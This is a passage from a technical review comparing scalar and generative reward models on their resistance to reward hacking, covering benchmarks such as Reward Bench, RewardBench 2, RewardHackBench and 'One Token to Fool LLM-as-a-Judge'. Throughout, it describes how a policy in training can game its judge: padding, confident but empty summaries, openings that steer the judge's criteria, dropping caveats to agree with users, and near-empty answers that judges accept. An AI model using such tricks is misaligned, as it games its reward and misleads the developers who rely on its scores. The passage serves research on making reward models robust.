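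Variation in a judge's criteria can still protect it from reward hacking. Suppose a trick raises a response's score by 3 points under one particular criterion. If the rubric always contains that criterion, the trick always gains 3 points. If the judge writes that criterion in one judgement out of ten, and the trick loses half a point in the other nine, the average change is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 points, and training discourages the trick. This works when different lists of criteria disagree about the trick. If "thoroughness", "depth" and "completeness" all reward padding, sampling a different one each time makes no difference. The protection therefore depends on whether differently worded criteria also differ in which tricks they reward, which is another empirical question.

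Finally, readable reasons let people spot abuse. A developer who sees many critiques that cite "comprehensive coverage" as a strength of bloated answers can fix the judge, but couldn't identify the problem from a scalar score of 8.3. Readable reasons don't make the judge itself harder to exploit, so they help only if people read the critiques, and a training run produces far more than anyone can read. If an exploit appears in one judgement out of 200, a reviewer who reads 100 random judgements has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 500 has a 92% chance. The reviewer then has to recognise it, which is difficult if the critique gives a plausible reason for a score that came from something else.

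### Quality, bias and noise

The opposing case is easier to follow with the judge's score split into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise.

Quality is what the developers want. Bias is the judge's average error over all the judgements it could write of the same responses. Noise is the rest of the error, which varies between judgements and averages to zero. A scalar judge gives the same score every time, so all its error is bias. For a judge that writes its own criteria, errors that depend on which criteria it writes count partly as noise.

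Bias in this sense can differ from response to response. If the judge overrated every response by 2 points, the error would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. An error that favours only confident-sounding responses doesn't cancel, so training can push the policy towards sounding confident.

Suppose the policy could change its answers in either of two ways. Checking facts more carefully would raise quality by 0.5. Adding a confident but empty summary would lower quality by 0.2 but raise the judge's bias by 1, so the score would rise by 0.8. Training reinforces the summary more strongly because it adds more to the average score. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would often hide the difference in a single comparison, but it mostly averages out over thousands of comparisons. It makes learning slower and less steady but doesn't change which option raises the average score more.

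Self-written criteria could therefore help by turning some of the bias into noise. Suppose a scalar judge overrates a flawed response by 2 points every time, while a generative judge does so half the time and otherwise scores it correctly. The average bias falls from 2 points to 1, so the flaw still raises the policy's reward, but by less. The theory doesn't predict how often this happens, or whether self-written criteria introduce new biases.

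### What voting can and cannot do

Since voting reduces only the noise, its effect on robustness depends on whether noise or bias is behind the judge's mistakes.

Voting can make a judge more consistently wrong if its judgements share a bias. Suppose a judge tends to overrate a flawed response, giving it 1 point more than a sound one on average, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.83, so the flawed response wins 64% of single judgements. Averaging over 32 judgements leaves the 1-point lead unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation of the difference to 0.5, so the flawed response wins about 98% of the time.

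Now suppose that the judge writes independent criteria each time and that 60% of the lists catch the flaw. When a list catches it, the sound response wins by some margin, and otherwise the flawed response wins by the same margin. As its supporters hope, voting then raises the sound response's win rate, from 60% for single judgements to about 87% for 32-sample votes, counting ties as half.

The equal margins matter because SPCT adds up scores rather than counting wins. Suppose the judge catches the flaw 60% of the time, and the sound response wins by 1 point when the judge catches it but loses by 2 points when the judge misses it. The average difference is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so voting favours the flawed response even though most judgements are correct.

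| Chance that the sound response wins | 1 judgement | 8 judgements | 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judgement overrates the flawed response by 1 point on average | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| 60% of judgements catch the flaw, with equal margins | 60% | 71% | 87% |
| 60% catch the flaw, but a miss costs twice as much as a catch gains | 60% | 32% | 20% |

A 60% catch rate can arise in two ways. In the second row of the table, the judge has a 60% chance of catching this particular flaw each time it looks. Another judge could have the same overall rate because it always catches 60% of flaws and never catches the other 40%. Voting would leave that judge's accuracy at 60%, however many judgements the developer combined. A policy in training would also tend to drift towards the flaws that the judge never catches, because those go unpunished. Independent random mistakes on a fixed test set are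 therefore a better sign than the same number of repeated mistakes.

Static tests hint at which kind is common. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing that reason before choosing between two stories. Taking the majority of 5 or 16 judgements improved accuracy only modestly, as expected if many of the errors repeat. However, these judges were not told to write criteria, and lists of criteria might vary more than free-form reasoning.

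The meta reward model in SPCT could in principle drop judgements that share a bias, which plain voting can't do. It would have to detect the bias, though, and it learned from the same preference labels as the judge. Filtering also can't help if every judgement of a response contains the error.

### How a policy could exploit the criteria

When a judge writes its criteria after reading the responses, the policy can influence the criteria. For example, two responses give advice on choosing a laptop. One deserves 9 for accuracy and 5 for coverage, and the other deserves the reverse. If the judge gives accuracy 60% of the weight and coverage 40%, the accurate response wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it swaps the weights, the broader one wins by the same score. A response that opens with the claim that good advice must consider every option might shift the weights towards coverage without being any better.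 DeepSeek-GRM-27B doesn't calculate its overall score from its criterion weights, so the effect on a real judge would be less exact, but the criteria are still part of the text that leads to the score.

GRPO limits this trick somewhat. If the judge scores a group of responses together, one list of criteria applies to all of them, and a response gains only if the list suits it better than the others. Once most of the policy's responses open with the same announcement, it gives none of them an advantage. Training then stops reinforcing the announcement but does not discourage it.

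A generative reward model can write criteria for unexpected faults, but the responses it judges may steer those criteria. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how easily responses can do this, which no theoretical result establishes.

The judge's own training is another weak point. SPCT's reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons, so the judge isn't penalised when they don't match its verdict. Suppose that a polished style predicts the label in 75% of training pairs, while the judge's attempts to check the content lead to the right label in 70%. Training then favours relying on style. The critique may still look like a careful check, because the KL penalty keeps the judge's text close to what the model wrote before this training. The policy would then be learning to satisfy a judge that rewards style, and a developer reading the critiques would have trouble noticing.

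When the judge has to work through a calculation to find an error, the written steps may be the only way it can reach the right verdict, and the score will then depend on them. Written reasons probably matter least on tasks where the judge can form an impression without them, such as rating tone or general helpfulness, which are also the tasks for which developers most need a judge.

### Formal results on the Bradley-Terry model

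Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

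n^(−s/(s + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons and s is larger for smoother reward functions. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as many comparisons. Language-model embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, for which the guarantee hardly improves with more data. Real reward models may do much better than this bound, but the bound can't explain why.

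The guarantee is also an average over responses from the model before training. It doesn't cover the unusual responses that a policy may write after thousands of updates, which is where reward hacking happens. Even within the training distribution, the bound on the gap between two responses' rewards gets looser as the preference becomes more one-sided. Part of the bound is multiplied by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability of preferring one response. This factor is about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

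Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient but not necessary, because a judge only has to rank responses correctly and an ordinary classifier can learn to do that too. They also prove that a judge that matches noisy human labels closely enough must agree with the true order to some degree. But with the theorem's three error allowances at 5% each, the judge must match 99.75% of the labels to guarantee 70% agreement with the true order. They regard label error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic, and no judge can match 99.75% of labels if 5% of them are randomly wrong.

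For reward hacking, the assumption about raters matters more. The theorem assumes that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, but are never more likely to be wrong than right. Raters who systematically prefer a longer, worse answer break this assumption. A judge that learned their preference perfectly would have the bias that a policy exploits, and the theorem would not protect against it.

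In experiments, Sun and colleagues used each judge to pick the best of 500 responses and scored the choices with a reference evaluator. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore doesn't seem to make a judge especially robust or fatally weak. None of the judges wrote any text, so the results aren't evidence for or against self-written criteria.

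*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) comes a little closer to scoring by criteria, since a multi-objective reward model predicts scores for several qualities of a response. It proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model orders pairs wrongly. The bound requires a true value for each score, which no dataset contains for a criterion that a judge has invented for one query.

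### Generative judges with a Bradley-Terry loss

*GRAM* links the two families of judge more directly, through their training losses. It trains a generative judge to name the better of two responses, A or B. Let Δ be the judge's raw score for the label A minus its raw score for B, so that the probability of A is sigmoid(Δ). If A is the better response, ordinary training minimises −log sigmoid(Δ), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

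Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 on the correct label, it asks for 1 − ε on the correct label and ε on the wrong one:

loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(Δ) − ε log sigmoid(−Δ).

Since log sigmoid(−Δ) = log sigmoid(Δ) − Δ, this simplifies to

loss = −log sigmoid(Δ) + εΔ.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is a penalty on large gaps. Without the penalty, the judge can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 (Δ ≈ 2.2), and greater confidence raises it. This may discourage the judge from relying too heavily on a single cue, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the labels.

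The derivation doesn't extend to a judge that writes criteria first. GRAM's resemblance to Bradley-Terry is also limited, because both of its raw scores depend on both responses. The judge could therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a Bradley-Terry model can't do.

*GRAM* also reports a preliminary comparison of the two kinds of judge, trained on the same preference data. The scalar judge was more accurate on new examples from that dataset, and the generative judge was more accurate on a different benchmark. The paper's explanation is that the scalar judge overfits more easily. If the generative judge's advantage on the different benchmark is real, it didn't depend on written criteria, because that judge wrote only a label. So if a criteria-writing judge generalises better than a scalar one in an experiment, further controls are needed to show that the criteria are the reason.

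### Reliance on surface cues

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies how different judges generalise from the same training data. It mainly compares a scalar judge with a linear head to an implicit reward model, the kind of judge that DPO produces. An implicit reward model scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. One theoretical result from the paper might seem to support the claim that written verdicts depend less on surface cues.

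To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. After one small update on a preference pair, a scalar judge's score for a new response then changes in proportion to

h(new) · h(chosen) − h(new) · h(rejected),

where h is the hidden state and the dot measures how closely two hidden states align. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, even when it uses completely different words. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the particular words match, so raising the score of one response can lower the score of a paraphrase. In an even simpler setting, where every response is a single word, the researchers prove that an implicit reward model does no better than chance on words absent from its training data. A scalar judge can still get these right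 if the hidden states capture the relevant meaning.

Experiments that trained all the weights supported the theory. In one, the better response always agreed with a statement and the worse one disagreed. On paraphrases of the training responses, scalar judges were right every time and implicit reward models only about 2% of the time. With a more realistic chat dataset, paraphrasing or translating the test responses lowered the scalar judges' accuracy from 75.2% to 66.5% and the implicit models' from 64.6% to 60.2%. When the test moved from chat to maths and code, the implicit models did better, scoring 72.0% against the scalar judges' 62.1%.

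The implicit reward model is the judge that does badly on paraphrases here, so the result gives no reason to think a scalar judge relies more on surface cues than a generative one. The paper also analyses a generative judge whose score is its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Like a scalar judge's updates, its updates depend mainly on hidden states, and in experiments it too was more robust to paraphrasing than the implicit models. The analysis doesn't cover judges that learn to write criteria or critiques.

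In this work, "surface cues" means only the particular words in a response. Length, flattery and an authoritative tone can all remain when the wording changes, and a hidden state can encode them. A judge could therefore be fully robust to paraphrase and still reward all three.

### Accuracy and the speed of training

Reinforcement learning depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spacing with reward variance, which is how widely a judge's scores spread over the responses the policy is likely to write. Scores of 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 4, 7 and 10, but with 1/900 of the variance.

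Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a set amount. This minimum is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. It applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the judge is. Two further theorems show that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that the best judge for one policy may be a poor choice for another. All three theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small update steps, and the last two also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

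Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the reference for true quality. One of the reward models they trained against was a copy of the reference with its scores compressed, which kept every pair ranked correctly but lowered the variance. It raised true quality much more slowly than Bradley-Terry models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those imperfect models even worked better than training on the reference directly. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall because of reward hacking. They therefore regard accuracy as useful protection against hacking, though it doesn't guarantee fast learning.

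A generative judge that gives whole-number scores can easily have low variance, because similar responses often get the same number. SPCT's reward doesn't correct this, and adding up several judgements doesn't guarantee a wider spread of scores relative to the scale.

Low variance in a judge's scores can also make the judge look more robust than it is. If a policy has barely changed after 500 updates, it has had little chance to exploit the judge's errors, so its quality won't have fallen much. A scalar judge with widely spread scores might show reward hacking in the same 500 updates just because it trained the policy faster. A fair experiment therefore has to compare the policies after similar amounts of optimisation, for instance at the same KL divergence from the starting model, as well as after the same number of updates.

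## Tests of fixed judges on fixed responses

The way to compare two judges that takes the least compute is to measure their accuracy on the same fixed responses. No policy is trained during such a test, so it can't show reward hacking directly, but it can show which mistakes a judge makes and how often.

### A matched comparison on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran the closest comparison between a Bradley-Terry model and a judge that writes its own criteria. They built both on Gemma-2-27B, trained them on the same preference data and tested them on four benchmarks.

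- Reward Bench shows the judge two responses to a query and asks for the better one. Its four parts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.
- PPE Preference asks which of two responses a member of the public preferred. It belongs to Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.
- PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers, such as maths, science and code, and asks which of two responses is correct.
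- RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it covers 49 real-world scenarios. Some items have two responses. Others have more, and the judge gets credit only for picking the best of them all.

The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent. PairRM is the pairwise scalar judge from earlier sections, and CLoud is the semi-scalar judge. Liu and colleagues rebuilt both on the same base model.

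| Judge | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
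| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

In these figures, the Bradley-Terry model scores higher than a single judgement from the generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on both PPE benchmarks and lower on Reward Bench and RMB. DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average is 1.3 points higher.

However, the Bradley-Terry model's total score on Reward Bench may be wrong. The total should be the average of the benchmark's four part scores, which the paper also reports. The Bradley-Terry model's part scores average 87.1, the total listed for PairRM, and PairRM's average 81.7, the total listed for the Bradley-Terry model. Either the two totals or the two sets of part scores seem to have been swapped. If the totals were swapped, the Bradley-Terry model wins three of the four benchmarks, and its average rises to 70.0, against 69.9 for the generative judge. If the part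 scores were swapped, the published ranking stands. A single judgement from the criteria-writing judge is therefore at best slightly more accurate overall than the Bradley-Terry model.

The averages also don't show how widely the judges differ in what they are good at. The next table breaks down RMB and PPE Correctness, which the possible mix-up doesn't affect.

| Task | Bradley-Terry model | CLoud | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement |
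|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, two responses | 83.0% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Harmlessness, two responses | 51.0% | 66.1% | 76.1% |
| Maths | 73.2% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Code | 68.8% | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Following instructions | 66.0% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

The generative judge's lead on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness, where the Bradley-Terry model did little better than chance. On code, the generative judge performed at about chance. Reward Bench shows the same split, with both scalar models beating DeepSeek-GRM-27B on ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning but losing to it on safety.

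DeepSeek-GRM-27B's advantage on safety may not come from its criteria. Besides the shared preference data, it was trained on general instruction examples and on a much larger model's judgements. This data could teach a model when a refusal is appropriate, and the Bradley-Terry model saw none of it. Removing the instruction examples lowered the generative judge's average after the first training stage from 68.8 to 63.3. CLoud's critique writer was trained on the same instruction examples and on critiques from the same larger model, but had no list of criteria, and it closed about 60% of the gap on harmlessness. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from the extra training and from writing any critique at all, though accuracy also fell when DeepSeek-GRM-27B had to judge without writing criteria.

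A fifth benchmark, ReaLMistake, tests whether a judge can tell if a single response contains an error. The score is the chance that the judge rates a random error-free response above a random faulty one, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 72.2%, the Bradley-Terry model 69.3% and an ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-27B 65.8%. The test suits DeepSeek-GRM-27B because its training included single responses labelled right or wrong, while the Bradley-Terry model was trained only on comparisons.

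### What the extra votes bought

The generative judge's lead is clearest with voting. Its 69.9 in the first table is for a judgement in which the model always writes its most likely next word. Voting needs varied judgements, so Liu and colleagues added some randomness. A single judgement then averaged 67.9, below the Bradley-Terry model's score on either reading. Eight votes raised the average to 70.6 and 32 votes to 71.0. CLoud gained only 0.3 points from eight votes.

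Increasing the number of judgements from one to 32 raised accuracy from 64.4% to 69.7% on RMB, but only from 59.5% to 60.4% on PPE Correctness. The smaller gain suggests that on checkable tasks the judge mostly made the same mistakes each time. Adding the meta reward model raised accuracy on PPE Correctness to 63.2%, still below the Bradley-Terry model's 66.7%.

The best result in the table, 72.8, takes far more compute than the scalar scores it beats. It uses 32 written judgements from a 27-billion-parameter model, plus a rating of each judgement by a second model of the same size, while the Bradley-Terry model processes each response only once. The paper does not compare the voting judge with a scalar baseline that uses equal compute, such as a much larger model or several models with their scores averaged.

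Other matched comparisons give conflicting results about which kind of judge is more accurate. *RRC* compares a scalar and a generative judge built from the same base model (LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct) and the same labelled preferences, and the generative one ranked responses much better. Feng and colleagues found the reverse when they trained their generative judges with GRPO, and in *GRAM* the more accurate judge depended on the test set. The training objective and the choice of test seem to matter at least as much as whether the judge outputs a number or text.

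### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards cover many more judges than these experiments do, but their entries differ in base model, size and training data. One of the larger leaderboards comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and not previously released. In five of its six domains, the judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing earns 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

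Five of the domains test whether a judge notices factual errors, checks precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), recognises correct maths, handles harmful requests properly and prefers answers that stay on topic. The sixth, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

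| Judge | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Language-model judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
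| Claude Opus 4 | Language-model judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters leads the table, ahead of general-purpose systems that are probably many times its size. Scalar judges can therefore be highly accurate on fixed responses, but this doesn't show that the scalar form is better, because the leading model also had different training data, and the general-purpose systems date from 2025 and weren't specially trained as judges. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each language-model judge, one asking for the best of the four responses and one asking for separate ratings, and reported whichever worked better.

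Maths is a good example of how a leaderboard can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest maths score on the leaderboard, but the scalar model did better at maths in the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues. This is probably because Gemini 2.5 Pro is much better at solving the problems itself. Among the Bradley-Terry models that Malik and colleagues trained, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at maths than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. If the choice of base model can outweigh a tenfold difference in size, it can easily hide a difference between scalar and generative judging.

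### Pairs on which judges disagree

A public benchmark may also flatter a model whose developers tuned it on similar questions. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look instead for responses that divide the judges. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten scalar reward models score everything. They then rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

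|(A's score for the first − A's score for the second) − (B's score for the first − B's score for the second)|.

If reward model A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the discrepancy is 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better in the ten cases with the largest discrepancies.

The ranking differs greatly from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader there, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of the contested pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. Its scores vary widely between tests. In the SPCT paper's list of published scores, it has the highest result of any model on Reward Bench, 94.1%, but only 56.6% on each half of PPE.

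The competition keeps only pairs on which two reward models disagree sharply, so when one is right the other is normally wrong, and the average score over all ten models is 50%. The score measures how often a model is right in these disagreements, so a score of 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong overall.

The result also depends on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a generative model working from a fixed list of criteria that includes both depth and conciseness. In one example, a user asked what would happen if a single lemming jumped off a cliff. The scalar model rated the shorter of two sensible answers higher, while Claude chose the longer one. Luo and colleagues count this as a length bias in the scalar model, but a user who wanted a quick answer might prefer the shorter one. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time,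 so the ranking is unlikely to reflect only Claude's preferences.

All ten competitors were scalar models, so the competition didn't test whether generative judges would do better. Luo and colleagues mention several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, that were made specifically for language models acting as judges. High scores on such a benchmark are little help in choosing between the two kinds of judge unless scalar models have been tested on it too.

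### Responses built to earn undeserved scores

Ordinary benchmarks contain few responses written to mislead the judge. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 items. Each item pairs a good response with a "hacked" one that looks good but has a deliberate fault. For the 784 items on law, policy and compliance, two qualified attorneys drafted or revised the good responses. The hacked responses in that part are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a simple preference for length can't explain the results. The other 419 items are general questions.

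The faults fall into five groups: false or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that covers up errors. Eight scalar reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Averages like these can hide a weakness that a policy could exploit almost every time. In some pairs, the worse answer agrees with the user by dropping caveats that a careful answer needs. The eight models preferred the careful answer in 21% to 77% of these pairs, and the model that scored 21% averaged 74% over the whole test. By contrast, six of the eight models chose correctly every time on one kind of broken reasoning. The weak points also differed from model to model. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than two much smaller ones.

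The same eight models averaged between 44% and 69% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which *Sailing by the Stars* describes as testing sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style biases. On chat questions, they scored between 17% and 55%. Guessing between two responses would be right about 50% of the time, so a judge that is right only 17% of the time is following some cue that usually points to the wrong answer, and a policy can learn to supply that cue.

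The main purpose of the *HARVE* paper is to repair such faults, and its method depends on how scalar models work. A scalar model's score is

r = w · h,

where h is the hidden state for the response and w is the list of weights in the linear head. Liu, Bo and colleagues collected examples in which the model preferred the hacked response and calculated how h differed, on average, between the hacked response and the good one. This gives one direction for each kind of fault. They then subtracted from w the part that lies along those directions, so that movement along them affects the score less. The rest of the network stays as it was, and nobody has to retrain it.

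This repair raised the rate of correct choices on the faults it targeted by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The hard RM-Bench average also rose for seven of the eight models, though accuracy on some untargeted faults fell by a few points. A judge that gives its verdict as text has no single list of weights that produces the score, so this repair can't be applied to it. The repair also requires the developer to know about a fault and have examples of it, and a policy in training may find a different one.

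Liu, Bo and colleagues tested no generative judges, but their 419 general questions come from the difficult chat part of Reward Bench. The SPCT paper reports scores on that part for both scalar and generative judges, which allows a rough comparison. The two scalar models built on Gemma-2-27B scored 86.2% and 86.8%. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 78.3% with one judgement, 81.8% with 32 votes and 85.7% when the meta reward model filtered the votes. The LLM-as-a-judge version, which had similar training but compared responses in pairs, scored 69.3%.

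This is the most direct evidence so far on misleading responses, and it favours the scalar judges. If writing criteria for each query made a judge harder to fool with off-topic or polished but faulty answers, DeepSeek-GRM-27B should have beaten the scalar judges here. It caught up only with the help of a filter that is itself a scalar model. However, the shared training data included OffsetBias, a dataset designed to correct the biases of automatic judges. The scalar models may have learned more from it than the generative one did, and they might do worse on faults that their training data didn't cover.

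### False positives in generative judges

Generative judges can also make mistakes that seem absurd to a human reader. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on a simpler task than rating open-ended answers. The judge receives a question, the correct answer and a response, and outputs whether the response matches the correct answer. The researchers submitted responses that contained no solution and counted how often the judge accepted them.

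The table shows the average false acceptance rate over ten such responses and five question sets. It also gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary test of the same skill.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% | 12.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.45% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.30% | 66.8% |
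| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.50% | 80.6% |

Master-RM-7B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are almost equally accurate on the ordinary test, but Master-RM-7B accepts about one empty response in 1,000, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepts two in three. The ordinary test doesn't reveal this difference because its responses are genuine attempts at an answer. Training does not favor genuine attempts if easier responses earn the same reward. In one run with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the policy collapsed into writing very short, empty responses, which the judge kept accepting.

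Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues had two of the judges write out their reasoning and took the majority verdict from five attempts. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but on one set of school maths problems it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. These results bear on the simplest difference between scalar and generative judges, which is whether the judge writes any text before scoring. They don't test written criteria, which these judges didn't use and had little need for because they already had the correct answer.

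Training data made far more difference. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned that 7-billion-parameter model to produce Master-RM-7B. They used 160,000 ordinary training examples from an earlier project, where a judge trained on the same examples had a false acceptance rate of 1.1%. They added 20,000 responses with almost no content, all labelled as wrong and none identical to the test inputs, and the rate dropped to 0.1%. Master-RM-7B matched GPT-4o in its agreement with human raters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

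Zhao and colleagues didn't test any scalar judges, which could have a similar weakness. Their results show that the ability to read and write isn't enough to make a judge resist crude tricks. They also suggest that a developer who finds a trick can often train a judge to resist it, as with the scalar models in *HARVE*.

Some biases do come from the form of the judge. A judge that reads responses side by side can favour whichever comes first, and the pairwise judge of Whitehouse and colleagues often did. A Bradley-Terry model can't have this bias. It is less dangerous in training than a bias towards padding or flattery, because the policy normally can't control the order in which the judge reads its responses. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise.

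### How well static accuracy predicts training results

A fixed set of responses can't contain what a policy will write after thousands of updates. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains a kind of response that always fools the judge. A benchmark with 2,000 pairs would include about two of them, and getting both wrong would lower the judge's score by 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's own responses is of this kind, and training doubles the odds of such a response every 100 updates. After 1,000 updates, about half of the policy's responses would fool the judge, but the judge's benchmark score would be unchanged.

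Frick and colleagues found that, among the best reward models of 2024, those with higher scores on Reward Bench tended to produce worse policies after training. Developers therefore could not rely on the static test to choose among these models. This finding was one of the reasons Frick and colleagues created PPE, which they checked against the results of actual training runs.

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model and got quite different results. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks, including maths, code and general knowledge. A model's score on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of its choices well, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The policy doesn't change in this setting, so the judge only scores the kind of response that a language model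 normally writes, which is also what the benchmark contains.

For the second use, reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 different reward models. The policy began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low accuracy on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but all those with accuracy between 49.8 and 68.5 raised the policy's average to roughly 60.

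Matching the reward model to the policy and its training prompts mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts than the training run used, and some of the most accurate reward models hardly improved the policy. The researchers found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary for a reward model but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a top-scoring model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

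These results may even make static accuracy look more informative about reward hacking than it is. For each run, Malik and colleagues reported the best version of the policy at any point in training. If quality peaked and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge, they would have reported the peak. A judge that a policy exploits late in training could therefore look as good as one that it never exploits.

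Luo and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who question whether accuracy on narrow datasets predicts results after training. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), among others, on the risk that developers tune reward models to public test sets without making them more robust. Razin and colleagues' findings on reward variance suggest one reason why accuracy is only weakly linked to results after training, which is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

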